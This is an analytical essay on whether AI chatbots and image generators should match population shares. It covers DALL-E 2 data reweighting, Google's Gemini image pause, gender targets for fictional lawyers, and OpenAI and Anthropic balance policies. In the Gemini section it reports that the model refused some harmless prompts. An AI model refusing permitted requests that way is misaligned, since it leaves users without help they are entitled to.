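The audit of synthetic panels also tested a simpler correction across its 30 demographic groups. When the models gave probabilities, they were fairly good at identifying the groups in which a given life event was more common, but their overall levels were wrong. The audit estimated one offset per option from groups whose real answers were known and applied it to the others. With ten known groups, the average error fell from 6.1 to 4.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.1 to 2.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Using the national figures instead gave an error of 4.9 points. With lists, the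 error was still about 7 points for both models after correction. This analysis was planned only after the earlier results were known, and it did not compare the correction with multilevel regression and poststratification, which can use the same real answers without any simulated people.

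## Which targets developers have chosen and whether outputs should match a population

Auditors can check a simulated panel against real survey answers because the panel is meant to estimate how a real population would answer. A chatbot or image generator has no such standard until its developer picks one. Developers have rarely named a population as the standard, and their clearest public statements on the subject are about images of people.

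### DALL-E 2 and Gemini

When OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, an image generator it previewed in 2022, it weighted the training data much as a pollster weights survey responses. It had filtered out violent and sexual images, and the filters skewed what was left. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6% less. An earlier model trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men when OpenAI prompted it for "a ceo".

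OpenAI then trained a classifier to estimate P, the probability that an image came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data, and gave each image a weight of P/(1 − P). If P is 0.8, the image is four times as likely to have come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, so its weight is 4. This is a form of the propensity weighting that Pew tested on its opt-in samples. After weighting, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. But the target was the unfiltered dataset, which was itself skewed, since the model trained on it also drew more male than female CEOs. OpenAI called fixing the original data a difficult problem that it was still studying.

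In July 2022, OpenAI announced another change, this time with a population as its target. When a prompt described a person but gave no race or gender, as "firefighter" does, DALL-E 2 would now show a mix of people closer to that of the world's population. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely as before to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

That figure implies that at most one user in 12 had said so before the change. But it measures variety, and is little evidence of whether the shares matched the world's. Users might have given the same rating to images divided equally among a dozen nationalities. The target is also ambiguous in the company's own example, because images of firefighters could be meant to match either the world's firefighters or the world's people, and a much smaller share of firefighters are women.

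Google ran into a harder version of this problem in February 2024, when it paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app three weeks after launch. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning also affected prompts that should not produce a range, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or those that specify a particular historical setting. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

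We would expect the first fault Raghavan described when one target covers prompts with different correct distributions. The numbers below show the share of women in the images for two prompts, under two simple ways of tuning. They are invented, because Raghavan gave no shares and did not explain the tuning method.

| Prompt | Correct share | Before tuning | Same tilt for both prompts | Same target for both prompts |
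|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| A US president in the 1800s | 0% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

The tilt that corrects the first prompt multiplies the odds of a woman by nine, which raises the share of women for the second prompt from 1% to 8%. A fixed target of 50% distorts the second prompt's outputs much more. A pollster would make the same mistake by weighting a survey of pensioners to the age distribution of all adults.

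An audit of the overall share of women could easily miss this. If 5% of prompts are like the second one, the correct share across all images is 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%. A model that shows 50% women for every prompt is off by only 2.5 percentage points overall, even though half of its images of presidents are wrong.

OpenAI's rule of leaving prompts unchanged if they specify race or gender would not have prevented such errors, because a date or place in a prompt can determine the race or gender of the people shown without mentioning either. Baum and Villasenor (2024) observed that image generators tended to reproduce stereotypes, and that attempts to fix this either failed to produce diverse images or added diversity where it was inappropriate.

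### Equal shares, real-world shares or users' shares

Even when a prompt should produce a range of outputs, a developer has to choose the share of each. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemma for children's stories about a lawyer, 18% of the lawyers were women. The researchers noted that women made up 41% of US attorneys in 2024, but they tuned the model towards 50%.

"Lawyers" could also mean several populations. According to the legal news site 2Civility, women are 56% of US law students and 50% of law firm associates, but were 28% of law firm partners in 2023. The last two columns below are calculated with the formulas for raising a single feature from 18%.

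| Target | Share of women | Weight on stories with a female lawyer | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm partners | 28% | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| US attorneys | 41% | 2.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal shares, or law firm associates | 50% | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Law students | 56% | 3.11 | 1.98 |

All four targets are easy to reach, so there is little mathematical reason to prefer one. The 28% target requires the smallest change only because it is closest to the skewed model's output.

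Matching real-world shares makes sense when users will treat the outputs as information about the world. A teacher who asks for 100 fictional attorneys to illustrate the profession would get a false picture from a model tuned to 50% women. But real-world shares change. According to 2Civility, women rose from 34.72% of US attorneys in 2015 to 41.31% in 2025, so a model matched exactly in 2015 would have been 6.6 points too low ten years later. Matching real-world shares also reproduces the effects of past barriers to the profession in stories that have no need to depict them.

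Equal shares avoid both problems and suit children's stories, which don't need to reflect the actual workforce. But the shares depend on how the developer defines the categories. When Shen and colleagues merged seven racial categories into four, the target for each category went from 14% of the images to 25%.

A third option is to match the people who use the model. Raghavan's appeal to users around the world suggests this option. Matching users literally would make 60% of fictional lawyers women if 60% of users were women, which is hard to defend. Asking users what mix they want is more plausible. But users select themselves, much as members of an opt-in panel do, and the makeup of the user base changes whenever the product reaches a new market.

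Language models also affect people who don't use them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of patients whose doctor takes notes with one. They say that no formula can settle which of these indirect stakeholders to prioritize, and suggest considering who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. Many of the children who hear the stories are not users either.

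### What developers ask for on contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In these documents, the companies ask for balance within each answer on contested questions, but neither asks for a mix of answers across conversations.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions from the best evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give context and different perspectives without taking a stance. But they should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong.

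OpenAI came close to setting a population target when it instructed models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". If acceptance alone counted, a 200-word answer on a question that splits the public 70/30 would give 140 words to the majority's view and 60 to the minority's. But OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts, or what to do when a popular view has weak evidence.

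In one case in the same document, a user insists that the model pick a side. In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and answers yes. The answer is random, as under distributional pluralism, but a fair coin gives each side a 50% chance regardless of how public opinion is divided.

OpenAI published a later version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains a strong default, as 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly request a viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice.

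Anthropic relies less on rules, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out considerations for its model Claude to weigh. On politics, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that people should get accurate and balanced responses that help them reach their own conclusions. Anthropic therefore trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigor. Under this principle, a view held by 10% of the public deserves as careful a treatment within an answer as one held by 90%, whereas OpenAI's 2025 wording called for proportion.

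The companies' tests for political bias follow the same approach. Anthropic's test, described in eWeek's *Anthropic*, gives a model pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and one to argue that it weakens it. The model is even-handed if both responses are equally detailed and engaged. Fortune (2025) reported that in Anthropic's November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. By April 2026, according to TokenFeed, Anthropic's latest models scored 95% and 96%. These scores don't depend on public opinion, so a model could score 100% whether the public splits 50/50 or 90/10 on an issue.

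A model that matched the population could fail by these standards. Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", a trait quoted in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. A model that sampled its opinions from the public would often sound like one or the other, even if it was balanced over a thousand conversations. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation would also count against such a model, because a sampled opinion can easily show two of the behaviors it measured. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that OpenAI never defined bias, but measured behaviors such as expressing personal political opinions and covering contested topics from one side.

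Government rules have not set a population target either. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* reports that President Trump signed an executive order under which the US government should buy only "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" models. The order applies only to government agencies, though companies may make the same changes in their public products. If 30% of Americans held a false belief, a model that stated it 30% of the time might be statistically unbiased, but it would be hard to call the model truth-seeking.

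For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, and used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The results changed the default behavior for every user and did not set what share of outputs should give each answer. OpenAI acknowledged that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

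No developer appears to have published a population target for a chatbot's answers to contested questions. Among deployed products, DALL-E 2 comes closest, with its reference to the world's population.

### Arguments for matching a population

One argument for matching is political legitimacy. A company that picks the answer to a moral question imposes its own view on everyone who asks. If the model instead gives each answer as often as the public does, the company no longer decides which view prevails.

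However, the company still chooses the population, the question and the list of possible answers, and the public might not want a model matched to a population. In OpenAI's study, the model that applied the Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on objectivity. This suggests that many people accept neutral answers. But the evidence is weak on the subjects where it matters most, such as political content, because disagreements clustered there. Participants also ranked single responses, so they never judged a mix of answers across conversations. About a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Weights could correct that imbalance, but they couldn't make up for the study's exclusion of people who can't read English.

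A second benefit is that minority views stay visible, since a matched model gives a view held by 30% of the public in three conversations out of ten. The benefit is much smaller for small minorities. Someone who asks five times has a 90% chance of never seeing a view held by 2% of the public (0.98⁵). An answer that covers every reasonable view would include it each time, if the developer counts it as reasonable.

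Matching would also make answers less uniform, which matters when millions of people ask the same model similar questions. If it always recommends the same names, plots or arguments, its users' work may become more alike. But a model can vary its answers without matching population shares. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a spread of answers may reflect a model's unsupported uncertainty rather than real disagreement among people. They add that a model is right to concentrate on one answer when a population largely agrees.

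The case for matching a population is clearest in simulation. A researcher who wants to predict a poll needs the share of the population that would give each answer, and a model that writes balanced essays doesn't provide it. The audits of simulated respondents show how far models still fall short. But even a perfect simulator would not need to respond to ordinary users in the same way. A developer could offer it as a separate model or as a mode that researchers request.

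### Arguments against matching a population

Matching a model's outputs to a population can make it give false answers to factual questions. If 5% of a population believed that the Earth is flat, a matched model would tell one user in 20 that it is. Supporters of matching can reply that it should apply only to questions of value, such as whether a city should expand its car-free streets or whether euthanasia should be legal.

 

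Many political questions mix values with facts. For example, whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on how immigration affects wages. Someone has to decide which questions a model should match the population's answers on, and that decision may shape the model's behavior more than the population shares used as targets.

Populations also hold prejudices, and a matched model would repeat them as often as people do. A developer can remove the bigoted answers and rescale the rest. If 60% of people give one answer, 30% give another and 10% give a bigoted one, the first two become 67% and 33%. An exponential tilt against only the bigoted answer approaches this result as the tilt gets stronger, because it keeps the other two answers at a ratio of two to one. The new distribution may be a better target, but it is no longer the population's, so matching the population can't be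 the developer's only justification for it.

The choice of population is political. In the survey data that Durmus and colleagues used, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians considered a strong economy more important than a good democracy. Developers of a model serving both countries could set a target of 62% if each country counts equally, or about 54% if each person does, because the United States has about 2.3 times as many people. They could also match each country's shares for users there, but the model would then mostly repeat the views that already surround those users. Defenders of matching can answer that every default, even a neutral one, favors someone, and that stating the population at least lets outsiders check and dispute the choice.

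The last objection is that a user who asks once and gets a yes can't tell whether 51% or 99% of people agree. If the user knows that the model samples its answers and starts out considering every possible share equally likely, one yes moves their best estimate of the share from 50% to 67%, whatever the true figure is. A user who doesn't know about the sampling may mistake the answer for the model's considered advice.

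A model can avoid this by stating the distribution within a single answer. It could report that 70% of adults in a named national poll said yes and 30% said no, then give the main reasons on each side. Every user would then see the minority view and how common it is. Current models are also better at stating distributions than at simulating the people in them. In Jang and colleagues' test, the shares that GPT-4o stated were less than half as far from the truth as those from its simulated people. The stated shares were still off by an average distance of 0.22, or 22 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the model should look up a real poll where one exists.

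A short story about one lawyer or a picture of one firefighter has to depict a particular person, so it can't state the shares. The case for matching across outputs is therefore strongest for stories, images and simulations, where each output can show only one possibility and none is the correct one. When people ask a question to learn or decide something, an answer that describes the disagreement usually serves them better.

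### Why weighting cannot choose the target

Weighting requires a target chosen in advance. In the lawyer example, the same formula produces 28%, 41%, 50% or 56% women, depending on the target, and it would produce 5% if that were the target. When targets conflict, the penalties determine how far each group falls short of its target, and these must also be chosen in advance.

Pollsters also have to choose a date and a definition of the population for their targets, and Song and Hong's comparison of Korean personas with several official counts showed that both matter. But the question a pollster is trying to answer usually determines most of these choices. A poll of how US adults will vote needs figures for the US electorate, and a census or a voter file can supply many of them. If the pollster gets the targets wrong, the election result can reveal the error, as it did for the 2016 polls that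 left education out of their targets.

When OpenAI weighted its filtered training images, it had data to check the weights against, as a pollster does. It could use the unfiltered dataset to measure what the filters had changed and whether the weights had undone it. No comparable dataset shows how often a fictional lawyer should be a woman, or how often a chatbot should favor euthanasia, so an audit can establish that a model reaches 50% but not that 50% was the right target.

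A developer could let the public choose the target through a survey, and weighting would help make that survey representative. Someone would still have to decide whom to survey, and whether a target that most respondents prefer should also apply to the people who reject it.
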